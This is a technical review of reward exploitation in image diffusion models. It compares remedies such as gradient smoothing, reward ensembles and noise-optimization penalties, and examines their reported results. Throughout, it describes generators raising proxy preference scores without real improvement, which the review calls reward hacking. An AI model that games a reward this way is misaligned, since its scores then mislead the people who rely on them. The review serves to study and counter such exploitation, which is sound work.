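They start from a result about Gaussian noise. Let ℓ be a loss whose size never exceeds C, however jagged it is, and let the smoothed loss be its average over noisy copies of the image:

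ℓ̂(x) = average of ℓ(x + σε) over Gaussian noise ε

The smoothed loss can't change faster than

C · √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.8 · C/σ

per unit of distance, so doubling the noise halves the steepest possible slope. The gradient also changes more slowly, by at most 2C/σ² per unit of distance. (The paper prints 2C/σ, but the integral in its proof gives σ².)

This guarantee is weak for images. At σ = 0.5, a loss between 0 and C could still fall from its maximum to zero over a distance of 0.63. Spread evenly over a 256×256 colour image, that is a change of about 0.0014 per value, which is too small to see. The bound is a worst case, and real networks may be much smoother after averaging, but this has to be tested experimentally.

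Smoothing also can't fix exploitation that doesn't depend on a jagged reward. The blueness score from the fox example has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging it over noisy copies leaves that gradient unchanged. The excessive push that Dandapanthula and Boffi traced to the guidance itself would remain.

In practice, Shen and colleagues don't use Gaussian noise, because they expect an accurate average to need an impractically large number of copies. They shift, resize, recolour and partly blank out the clean-image estimate x̂₀, and average the gradient over ten such versions:

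g = (1/10) · Σ ∇ℓ(T(x̂₀))

where T is one random alteration. They give a second smoothness result to support this, but it covers noise that is added independently of the image. Shifting or blanking out part of a picture doesn't fit that description.

They may also be too pessimistic about Gaussian noise. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) describes a guidance framework with the same kind of Gaussian smoothing and notes that using fewer noisy copies hardly hurts performance. It suggests that the injected randomness may matter more than an accurate average.

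To see how the alterations affect the gradient, Shen and colleagues took 1,000 gradient steps from a random background without a diffusion model. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifier produced nothing recognisable. With ten alterations, the colour and shape of the target bird began to appear, though the researchers say that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training. *GLIDE* (2021) had reported a similar result for text guidance. A version of CLIP trained on noisy images compared favourably with the public CLIP as a guide, and didn't need tricks such as data augmentation.

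### Better scores on both axes, with two changes at once

In the face experiments, the new method beat FreeDoM, which it builds on, on both the match to the condition and FID.

| Condition | FreeDoM distance | New distance | FreeDoM FID | New FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

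The guidance is designed to reduce the distance, so these results show no loss of steering reward. On ImageNet, where one version of CLIP steered and a larger one graded, the score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. The two versions may share weaknesses, though.

The new method also changes the step size, so the gains may not come from smoothing. It uses a Polyak rule, which sets the length of the guidance step to

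η · ‖ε̂‖ / ‖g‖

where η is a constant and ε̂ is the predicted noise. A shorter gradient therefore gives a longer step. Averaging over alterations tends to shorten the gradient, because parts that disagree cancel out, and the Polyak rule then more than makes up for it. The two changes interact, and Shen and colleagues don't report image results for each one separately.

The human motion experiments leave out the alterations because no neural network computes the loss, so any gain there comes from the step size. For the prompt "the person is walking", the loss for missing the target fell from 1.64 with FreeDoM to 0.43, and the loss for hitting obstacles fell from 7.55 to 0.31. The Polyak step-size rule can evidently raise the reward a lot by itself. Smoothing may still explain the better FIDs, but the paper has no sweep of guidance strength, so we can't tell whether weaker FreeDoM guidance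 would have improved them too.

The extra computation is small. Each denoising step took 0.541 seconds without alterations, 0.571 with ten and 0.625 with thirty, so ten alterations added under 6%. The steering network in this test, CLIP-B/16, is small compared with the diffusion model, and a large preference model would add more time.

### Smoothing over time

A recent test in guidance itself comes from Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*. By "robust" they mean a classifier trained on noisy images, not attacked ones. They compare it with one trained on clean images only, which they stabilise by applying it to x̂₀ and keeping a running average v of its gradients:

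v ← 0.99 · v + 0.01 · g

The task was to steer 64-pixel photographs of celebrities towards the label "female". The experimenters varied the guidance strength for each method, generated about 50,000 images per setting, and measured FID against real photographs of the target class. The stabilised ordinary classifier reached the lowest FID, 13.9, and the robust classifier's FID was higher even at its best strength. For both classifiers, FID fell as guidance increased, then rose when it became too strong.

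Because of the sweep, this result does account for weaker guidance. It is less informative about reward, because the guiding classifier also scored the images and almost every method satisfied it at high strengths. The task was also easy, since 58% of the photographs in the collection already carry the target label.

The running average steadies the direction, but it also weakens early guidance. It starts at zero, so with a constant gradient it reaches only about 10% of full strength after 10 of the 400 steps and 63% after 100. Vaeth and colleagues chose this deliberately, because early gradients are unreliable. Dandapanthula and Boffi found the largest excess during early guidance, so a plain schedule that starts weak and grows might work just as well, but the experiments don't include one.

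### Flattening the reward during fine-tuning

The most developed recent work on smoothed preference rewards concerns fine-tuning, not guidance during sampling. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, consider a fully robust preference model impractical because it would need a larger network and more labelled data. They instead train against the lowest reward near each generated image:

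r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ < ρ ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r/‖∇r‖)

The approximation takes one small step in the direction that lowers the reward and computes the training gradient there. The method does the same with the diffusion model's weights before each update. Both steps have size 0.01.

Kim and Sim call the drop in reward from x to its worst neighbour the sharpness. During one kind of fine-tuning, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two preference models that were not used in the training. But if sharpness rises and quality falls as training goes on, the two will correlate even if neither causes the other.

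The main experiments add the method to four existing ways of fine-tuning on HPS v2. These four differ mainly in which denoising steps the reward gradient passes through. This table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench, a set of test prompts, before and after adding the method.

| Fine-tuning method | HPS v2.1 (training reward) | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
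| None (base model) | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 → 31.16 | 21.34 → 21.52 | 0.477 → 0.540 |

The remedy raised the training reward every time, so again there was no reward loss. It also raised both held-out rewards. Without it, models trained with DRaFT and AlignProp scored slightly lower than the base model on PickScore, a mild sign of exploitation.

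A higher training reward makes the held-out gains harder to interpret, because the remedy may simply have made training more effective. In the table, plain ReFL and DRTune with the remedy have similar training rewards (31.08 and 31.16) and almost the same held-out scores, so switching from DRTune to ReFL helped about as much as adding the remedy. The study doesn't include remedied runs stopped early at the baseline's reward, which would be the fine-tuning version of the lower-strength baseline.

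*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) shows why this matters. A common safeguard penalises the fine-tuned model for moving away from the base model. With the penalty, training took longer to reach a given reward, but the exploitation at that reward looked much the same as without it. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) uses a fairer design, training every method until its aesthetic score approaches 6.0 and then comparing the other scores.

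The gains were small on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. With ReFL on DrawBench, the training reward rose from 29.45 to 29.81, and PickScore rose from 22.38 to 22.51, compared with 22.45 for the base model. The bracketed gains for this model are mostly copied from the Stable Diffusion XL table and overstate the improvement, so it is safer to subtract the scores directly.

The longer version of *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests the two nudges separately. Only the image nudge could carry over directly to guidance, because guidance keeps the weights fixed. On a second set of prompts, the image nudge alone raised AlignProp's ImageReward from 0.032 to 0.453, compared with 0.528 for both nudges together. With DRTune, it raised the training reward from 34.93 to 35.09 but lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, so it didn't reliably prevent exploitation.

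The evidence on realism is mixed. With the remedy, FID measured against the base model's images fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune. Seventeen people also compared images made with and without the remedy, and they preferred the visual quality of those made with it in 57% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and training method. Kim and Sim describe this survey as too small for firm conclusions.

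### Robust preference rewards in guidance

Work from 2025 or 2026 that steers a diffusion model with an adversarially trained preference reward and measures the trade-off is hard to find. Kawar and colleagues had suggested extending their method to CLIP, and later work has covered parts of that plan. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) trains a version of CLIP with more meaningful gradients and uses it to steer an ImageNet diffusion model from text, but shows only example images for this use. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) optimises random images to match a caption, which produces recognisable features of the subject with robust CLIP but mostly noise with ordinary CLIP. This shows that robust CLIP has better gradients, but the experiment doesn't involve a diffusion model, so it doesn't show how much one would benefit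 from them.

Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, use adversarial changes during sampling to increase the reward. At each step, their method alters the attention values in one part of the network to lower the reward, then moves the image away from the result. It achieved the highest target reward in every setting they tested, in 30–65% less time than the methods they compared it with.

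## Reward ensembles and judges that share their blind spots

Adversarial training and smoothing are meant to fix a single reward, while a reward ensemble combines several rewards unchanged and relies on their errors being different. Its effectiveness depends on the rule for combining the scores and, probably more, on how much the errors differ.

### Sums, minimums and penalties for disagreement

Ensembles usually combine rewards with a weighted sum, R(x) = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ(x), which is the mean when the weights are equal and sum to 1. Researchers working on language models have tried more cautious rules. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares the mean with the minimum, which keeps only the lowest score, and with the mean minus a multiple of the variance between members' scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtract the standard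 deviation instead and also try the median.

The scores in this table are invented. They come from three scorers on a common scale.

| Image (invented data) | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exploits one scorer | 4.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Real improvement that one scorer misses | 2.0, 2.0, −0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
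| Exploits all three | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The mean reduces the effect of a scorer's mistake without removing it, so here it ranks the image that exploits one scorer above the first real improvement. The minimum and the disagreement penalty mark that image down, but they also mark down a real improvement that one scorer scores too low. The median works in both cases as long as most members are right, but none of the rules helps with the last row.

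Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse than the other three. It can also make image guidance change direction abruptly between steps, because its gradient comes only from whichever scorer is lowest at the time.

The minimum and the median also need scores on a common scale. Eyring and colleagues report that PickScore mostly falls between 20 and 30 and HPS v2 between 0.2 and 0.4, so PickScore would never be the minimum. ReNO avoids this problem with a weighted sum. With each score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ImageReward has a weight of 4, HPS v2 and CLIP have 1 each, and PickScore has 0.5. ImageReward has 62% of the total weight, so an image that exploits it alone keeps most of the benefit.

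### Single and combined rewards in ReNO

Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO on the one-step generator SD-Turbo with every combination of the four rewards. They graded the results with two scorers that ReNO had not used as rewards. One, from the benchmark T2I-CompBench, answers questions about whether each object has the colour, shape or texture given in the prompt. The other predicts how attractive an image is from the image alone.

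| Steering reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIP | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| HPS v2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |
| All except CLIP | 0.778 | 0.630 | 0.746 | 5.713 |

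ImageReward alone achieves 92% to 95% of the ensemble's gain on colour, shape and texture. Adding the other three rewards mainly helps the aesthetic score, which falls slightly with ImageReward alone but rises with all four. A remedy should have this effect, though here it is small.

CLIP seems to be the weak member. Adding it lowered the aesthetic score in every combination, and leaving it out of the full ensemble barely changed the other three measures.

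In another of their tests, on 150 prompts, steering with CLIP alone raised the CLIP score from 0.362 to 0.483, while steering with the ensemble of four raised it only to 0.437, a 38% smaller gain. The colour score rose from 60.4% to 70.1% with CLIP alone and reached 82.1% with the ensemble. Because steering with CLIP alone was also improving colour, stopping it early at a CLIP score of 0.437 would probably not have closed the gap.

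The graders are less independent than they look. ImageReward uses features from BLIP, an image-and-text network, and a BLIP model also grades colour, shape and texture. The aesthetic scorer is a small network on top of CLIP. Eyring and colleagues also steered with this scorer, and its score rose but the pictures did not always look better.

They also left each reward out of the steering in turn and used it as a judge. Between 74% and 98% of images improved on the reward left out, depending on the generator and the reward. But HPS v2, PickScore and the CLIP score all use the same size of CLIP network, ViT-H/14, so leaving one out still leaves two similar rewards in the steering. ImageReward is a more informative judge, and 81% to 90% of images improved on it. With the full ensemble, SD-Turbo's score on GenEval, which relies on an object detector, rose from 0.49 to 0.62. This is better evidence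 that the ensemble improves images, but it doesn't show whether the ensemble works better than single rewards.

### Choosing the weights with a better judge

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, tested the same four rewards during sampling, with the base model frozen. Their method, MARTINI, uses a small set of examples graded by a better judge to learn how to combine the rewards. In the image experiment, the judge was Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which provided either 32 scores or 128 rankings per task. MARTINI did not use the judge during steering.

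The target was the reward tilt that this judge would produce. The table gives the distance from that target in an image-feature space and the difference in average reward. Where it gives two figures, the first comes from using scores for learning or selection, and the second from using rankings.

| Steering reward | Distance from target | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 7.51 |
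| Equal weights | 0.060 | 2.73 |
| ReNO's weights | 0.050 | 2.10 |
| Best single reward | 0.050 / 0.042 | 2.57 / 2.04 |
| Learned weights | 0.032 / 0.037 | 1.27 / 1.71 |

Weighting the rewards equally came no closer to the target than using the best single reward, and ReNO's weights did about as well as that single reward. Combining rewards clearly helped only when the weights were learned from the judge. The comparison favours the learned weights because the same judge defined the target, but the best single reward was also chosen using that judge.

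The experimenters varied guidance strength and used each method's best setting, so the advantage doesn't come from comparing strong guidance with weak. The table covers only the seven tasks, out of 19, where they could estimate the target reliably. Equal weights and ReNO's weights did better than the learned weights on a separate measure that also penalises lost variety.

### What happens when a weak reward joins the training

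The most detailed studies of exploitation with several rewards use fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about guidance. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026), which combines rewards during sampling, cites earlier findings that steering at that stage is less prone to over-optimization.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. They first measured how often each of four rewards matched people's choices between two images. CLIP matched in 60.3% of cases, HPS in 72.9%, and two newer rewards, ICT and HP, in 87.6% and 88.5%. They call CLIP and HPS weak rewards and ICT and HP strong ones. Their group also developed ICT and one of the two datasets in this test, which may inflate ICT's score.

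Fine-tuning on CLIP alone for 400 updates raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. After 200 updates, CLIP had risen by 3.4% while HPS and HP had fallen by less than 0.1%, so stopping then would have kept nearly half the CLIP gain and avoided almost all of the losses.

Adding more rewards didn't reliably stop reward exploitation. An earlier version of the paper, *Strong Reward Only*, states that multi-reward optimization "does not inherently prevent reward hacking" and depends on how reliable the rewards are. The paper measures this with the joint domination rate, the share of images that beat the base model's image on every reward, and the joint collapse rate, the share that lose on every reward. These rates avoid a problem with averages, which can hide a large gain on one reward and losses on the rest.

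| Fine-tuning reward | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| All four, equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| All four, weights 2:3:2:3 (ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS) | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto-guided method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

If the ICT and HP comparisons were independent coin tosses, 25% of images would be better on both. For the equal-weight ensemble, the share is only slightly more than 25%, even though its training included both rewards.

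The new method makes 50 images per prompt before training and records the Pareto front of their scores. Training then moves each image's scores towards this front, pairing the two sets of scores so that the total distance between them is smallest. GPT-4o periodically inspects samples for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the weak reward responsible and goes back to an earlier checkpoint. Once only the strong rewards remain, training continues with a front that improves along with the images.

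Dropping weak rewards seems to matter a lot. When Ba and colleagues added the GPT-4o check to training on the precomputed fronts, the share of images better on all four rewards rose from 7.4% to 14.9%, and the share worse on all four fell from 7.2% to 4.3%. Both shares still include CLIP and HPS, the rewards the check is meant to remove.

The claimed 11-point gain over the best baseline is less secure. Fine-tuning on HP alone reportedly beat the base model on HP for 90.3% of images and on ICT for 52.5%. At least 42.7% of images must then have improved on both, but the reported figure is 36.2%, so one of these numbers appears to be wrong. If the separate win rates are right, the new method leads by at most about 5 points. The new method also ended up training on ICT and HP, so that column evaluates it on its own training rewards.

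Human judgements support the same general conclusion. Ten annotators preferred the new method's images to the base model's in 76% of comparisons, to the 2:3:2:3 ensemble's in 80%, and to those from the model trained on HP alone in 61%. These results suggest, indirectly, that the weighted ensemble did not improve on the base model and that one strong reward worked better than a mixture of strong and weak ones.

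Ba and colleagues also fault the standard loss, C − Σ wᵢrᵢ, for using the same target C on every prompt when some prompts allow higher scores than others. But C disappears from the gradient, so its value can't affect training. The problem is that the loss has no stopping point for each prompt. Adding one through a weighted sum of the recorded limits, without the matching step, raised the share that scored better on both strong rewards to only 29.8%.

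### Errors that none of the rewards detects

An ensemble can fail even without a weak member. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found errors that every reward in their ensemble missed. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, which builds an image token by token and isn't a diffusion model, so their evidence is less relevant to guided diffusion than the previous study's.

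Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images that matched the prompt less well. Training on GDino, an object detector, produced simple scenes with recognisable objects but lowered the aesthetic and preference scores. Combining the two gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked saturated. Under every reward, including the combination, the images had duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and merged objects.

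Hong and colleagues then tested the rewards directly on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such a defect. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, no better than chance given the sample size, and the aesthetic scorer did so in 42%. ImageReward was the most accurate existing reward, at 68% with ties counted as half. The researchers' own ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 examples, reached 80%.

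They added ArtifactReward to each training setup and measured realism on a separate benchmark, WISE, where the untrained model scored 0.36.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Adding GDino to HPS raised realism by 0.03, while adding ArtifactReward, which detects the kind of error the other two miss, raised it by 0.12. Adding ArtifactReward also lowered the HPS model's aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The existing rewards all raised realism above the untrained model's level, so on this benchmark their blind spots limited the improvement but did not reverse it.

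A second reward can help a lot when it covers what the first ignores. In another fine-tuning study, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, training only on GenEval's object checks led to missing or simplified backgrounds. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes while keeping the requested objects. But HPS is useless against warped rackets, so a reward's usefulness in an ensemble depends on the exploit it has to stop.

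### Fifty class and prompt pairs

Exploitation that a second scorer can detect also occurs during sampling, without fine-tuning. *When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, presented at ICML 2026, examines 50 pairs of an ImageNet class and a text prompt. The sampler, from *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), generates images of a given class and doesn't take text as input, so the prompt can influence the image only through the reward.

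In one pair, the class was panda and the prompt asked for a lion. Steering with HPS v2 turned the pandas into convincing lions, and a classifier not used in the steering gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. According to the study, steering can move legitimately between classes this close together, as measured by the distance between their descriptions in CLIP's text features.

The result changes beyond a certain distance. The steered images still had an HPS v2 score of 0.34, close to the value for matched classes and high for a scorer that mostly ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. But two held-out classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14. ImageReward averaged −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matched pairs, a difference of a quarter of its usual range. In DINOv2's features, the images were far from both the original class and the prompted one, so they were not simply good pictures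 of the wrong animal. Steering with PickScore produced the same pattern.

A probability of 0.14 is still far above the 0.001 that a uniform guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give. Every image might faintly resemble its target, or about one in seven might succeed completely while the rest fail. The DINOv2 result fits the first explanation better, at least for most of the images.

The researchers also tried a remedy, replacing the reward r with

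r + λπ

where π measures how valid the image looks to a classifier and λ sets how much that counts. Raising λ preserved the class better and lowered the steering reward, along a smooth curve. They call this "a tradeoff, not a fix".

A sampler can preserve a class without satisfying the prompt, for example by returning a good image of a panda when the prompt asked for something else. The extra term would also have to preserve the class better than weaker guidance does at the same reward. A classifier that supplies π is part of the steering, so it can no longer serve as a held-out judge.

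### How shared errors weaken ensembles and audits

The 50-pair study treats its four checks as proxies rather than ground truth because they all come from what it calls a CLIP-style pretraining ecosystem and may share that ecosystem's blind spots.

A simple model shows how much this matters for an ensemble. Suppose each of k rewards equals the true quality plus an error. The errors all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

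σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging four rewards with independent errors gives an error variance of σ²/4, so the typical error is half that of a single reward. If the errors have correlation ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.85σ² and the typical error falls by only 8%. Adding more rewards with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 0.8σ². A disagreement penalty is also weaker, because the expected variance between members is σ²(1 − ρ), a fifth of what it would be with independent errors.

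Better weights can't make an ensemble capture what none of its rewards measures. Sargood and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of any combination can't fall below the variation in the true reward that remains once all the scores are known. They also show that one image can beat another on every available reward and still be worse by the true one, so a high joint domination rate doesn't guarantee quality.

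Eisenstein and colleagues measured how shared pretraining affects reward models for language. They pretrained the same network five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several outputs, models from the same pretraining run rated its choices higher than models from other runs did. The difference persisted in larger networks. Agreement on ordinary images is thus a poor predictor of whether two image rewards will agree on images that exploit one of them.

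Ensembles from separate pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run, but they still failed when the errors didn't come from pretraining. For example, summaries tuned for factual accuracy became too short, and every member of the ensemble still gave them high scores. HPS v2 and PickScore are closer to the single-run case because both start from a ViT-H/14 CLIP.

The same correlation makes the held-out gap, the difference between the standardised gains on the steering reward and on a held-out one, a weaker measure of exploitation. Suppose guidance raises the steering reward by 2 standard deviations through exploitation alone, and both scores have the same spread. A held-out scorer whose errors have correlation ρ with those of the steering reward will rise by about 2ρ, which leaves a gap of 2(1 − ρ). The gap falls from 2 when the errors are independent to 0.4 when ρ = 0.8, and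 in the second case the held-out score rises by 1.6, which looks like a large real improvement.

A related judge's objection is therefore fairly strong evidence, though its approval is weak evidence. In the 50-pair study, the checks disagreed with HPS v2 despite their shared background, so the correlation is more likely to have hidden some exploitation than to have produced false signs of it. The four objections still can't count as four independent findings, because the checks may also all penalize unusual but acceptable images. DINOv2 is probably the most independent of them, since it was trained on images without captions.

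## Noise optimization judged by people and by a language model

People don't have a CLIP network's blind spots, and a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o may share fewer of them than another preference scorer. Researchers have used both kinds of judge to evaluate noise optimization, a form of steering. They disagree about whether a remedy should constrain the noise or the finished images.

### Adjusting the noise

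For a given prompt and base model, the random noise alone determines the image. Noise optimization generates an image, calculates how the reward would change with each noise value, adjusts the noise and generates the image again. The model stays frozen, as in reward guidance, but the reward is always computed on a finished image instead of a blurry estimate of the clean image. The method is slow because every adjustment needs a full sampling run.

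ReNO optimizes the noise for one-step generators, and *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) does so for ordinary diffusion models. Its method, DNO, uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of 50 steps, and it optimizes that noise as well as the starting noise. This gives it about 50 times as many values to adjust, and the reward rises faster than when it optimizes only the starting noise.

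Without a safeguard, DNO quickly exploits simple rewards. Tang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a black duck and rewarded brightness, and after 50 updates the duck was white. They attribute this to noise vectors that a Gaussian distribution would practically never produce, and that the network was therefore not trained on. A vector of zeros is an extreme example. It has the highest probability density of any noise vector, but samples from the Gaussian almost never come near it, and the model turns it into a picture with no recognisable content.

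DNO's remedy is to keep the noise statistically plausible. It cuts the noise z into pairs of values and checks that the pairs average about zero and that their covariance matrix is close to the identity. It repeats the check on 100 random reorderings of z and maximises

r(image from z) + γ · average of [log p₁ + log p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are bounds on how likely real noise would be to deviate this far in its mean and covariance, and γ is the weight of the penalty.

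With the brightness reward, the penalty slowed the optimization slightly and kept the pictures closer to their prompts. Tang and colleagues also show pairs of images with almost the same reward, and the animal is more likely to be the wrong colour in the image made without the penalty. Comparing images with similar rewards is the right approach, but they show only a few examples. With Aesthetic Score, the CLIP-based predictor of how attractive an image is, the penalty hardly affected the speed of optimization and stopped HPS v2 and PickScore from falling.

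### MIRA's penalty on the images

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, consider a constraint on the noise insufficient. Their method, also called MIRA, is meant to penalise changes in the images themselves. Its loss is

L(z) = −r(x₀) + β · KL[p(x₀ | z) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀)]

where z₀ is the noise before optimization, β is the weight of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

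Their argument is that two nearby noise vectors can lead to very different images. They prove it for a simple process, xₜ₋₁ = θxₜ + εₜ with |θ| > 1, where εₜ has variance σ². After T steps from starting values z₁ and z₂, the divergence between the results is

KL = [θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ²ᵀ − 1))] · (z₁ − z₂)²

Over many steps, the factor in front approaches (θ² − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1, that is about 0.1 for θ = 1.1 and about 50 for θ = 10, so some processes greatly magnify small differences. But a trained model doesn't change during sampling, and for any fixed θ the two distributions converge as z₁ approaches z₂. The proof therefore only rules out a single bound that holds for all models.

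The argument also doesn't apply to DNO, which sets no limit on the distance from the starting noise. DNO accepts any noise with plausible statistics, including a completely new draw. A better objection is that DNO checks only means and covariances, so an optimizer might find noise that passes both checks but is abnormal in some other way.

Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly for images, so MIRA replaces it with

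Σ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²)

where s is the score, the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy image rises fastest. This replacement has problems. The program computes the z₀ term once and it never changes, so it drops out of the gradient and can't pull the picture back towards the original. The sum can also fall below zero, which a real divergence can't. And by the formula in the derivation, s is the noise added at that step divided by −σₜ, so σₜ²‖s‖² is just the squared length of that noise. On this reading MIRA constrains the noise after all. A program that takes s from the network's own prediction would get something that depends on the image, but the theory still gives little reason to expect a good measure of drift. The case for MIRA therefore rests on its experiments.

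### How much reward MIRA gives up

The main tests use Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 45 prompts of the form "generate an image of a fly", each naming a different animal. DNO and MIRA both took about five minutes per image.

Zhai and colleagues measured drift with CMMD, the distance based on CLIP features, and got 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. The reference was 900 images from the base model, so a method that did nothing would have scored best. They don't give the CMMD of a fresh batch of base-model images, which would show how close 0.063 is to no change.

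The appendix gives the average rewards. The last column is calculated from them.

| Steering reward | Base model | MIRA | DNO | Share of DNO's gain that MIRA keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.367 | 5.646 | 9.044 | 8% |
| PickScore | 20.390 | 21.161 | 25.568 | 15% |
| HPS v2 | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.287 | 78% |
| Brightness | −0.123 | 0.805 | 0.945 | 87% |
| Darkness | 0.087 | 0.894 | 1.044 | 84% |

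MIRA gives up 92% of the gain in Aesthetic Score. Generating 30 ordinary images and keeping the highest-scoring one reached 6.044 in under a minute, more than twice MIRA's gain in less than a fifth of the time. Little can be concluded from the HPS v2 row because both gains are tiny. Tang and colleagues reached 0.324 with DNO in five minutes, so the DNO run in this row seems to have gone badly.

For Aesthetic Score, the obvious lower-strength baseline is DNO stopped early. Tang and colleagues report that DNO reached 5.754 after one minute, above MIRA's 5.646. They used 50 denoising steps and MIRA's tests used 100, but a short DNO run should still come close to MIRA's reward. Zhai and colleagues note that early stopping would improve the match to the prompt and lower the reward, but they don't compare early-stopped DNO with MIRA.

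Fine-tuning studies suggest this comparison could matter a lot. The KL penalty in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* only delayed exploitation. *Explore or Converge?*, which used the same base model as MIRA's main tests, reports that its method showed little exploitation until Aesthetic Score reached about 7, so there may not be much exploitation to prevent at 5.6.

The results for brightness and darkness are better evidence for MIRA. MIRA kept most of the gain, while in one example DNO turned a white cat into an almost completely black picture. The base model rarely makes such bright or dark images by chance. The best of 50 ordinary samples averaged 0.105 on brightness, compared with 0.805 for MIRA.

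### What people preferred

Zhai and colleagues also recruited 100 anonymous volunteers and limited the studies to 50 images to save the volunteers' time. They saw two images for the same prompt and chose the one they would rather get, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against aesthetics as they saw fit. An answer of "neither" or "both" counted as half a win.

| Base model | Steering reward | MIRA compared with | Preference for MIRA |
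|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Aesthetic Score | DNO | 80.30% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | HPS v2 | DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | HPS v2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

The drop from 80% to 56% may not be due to the larger base model, because the reward and the prompts changed too. Aesthetic Score doesn't depend on the prompt, so DNO can raise it even if the image no longer shows the animal named in the prompt. HPS v2 takes the prompt into account, which probably makes that kind of exploitation harder.

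The paper gives no error ranges for these studies. If each used 50 pairs, the standard error could be as large as 7 percentage points however many people voted, because votes on the same pair aren't independent. With an error that large, 80.30% is clearly different from an even split, but 55.75% isn't.

Even the 80.30% is evidence only that people dislike what DNO does at full strength. They didn't compare MIRA with the base model or a shorter DNO run, both of which should be much closer to MIRA on Aesthetic Score.

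### GPT-4o's verdicts

GPT-4o judged many more comparisons than the volunteers did. For Aesthetic Score on the animal prompts, it preferred MIRA to DNO in 80.0% of cases, almost exactly the volunteers' figure. This agreement is reassuring, but the case was an easy one, and the two human studies with closer votes have no matching GPT-4o result.

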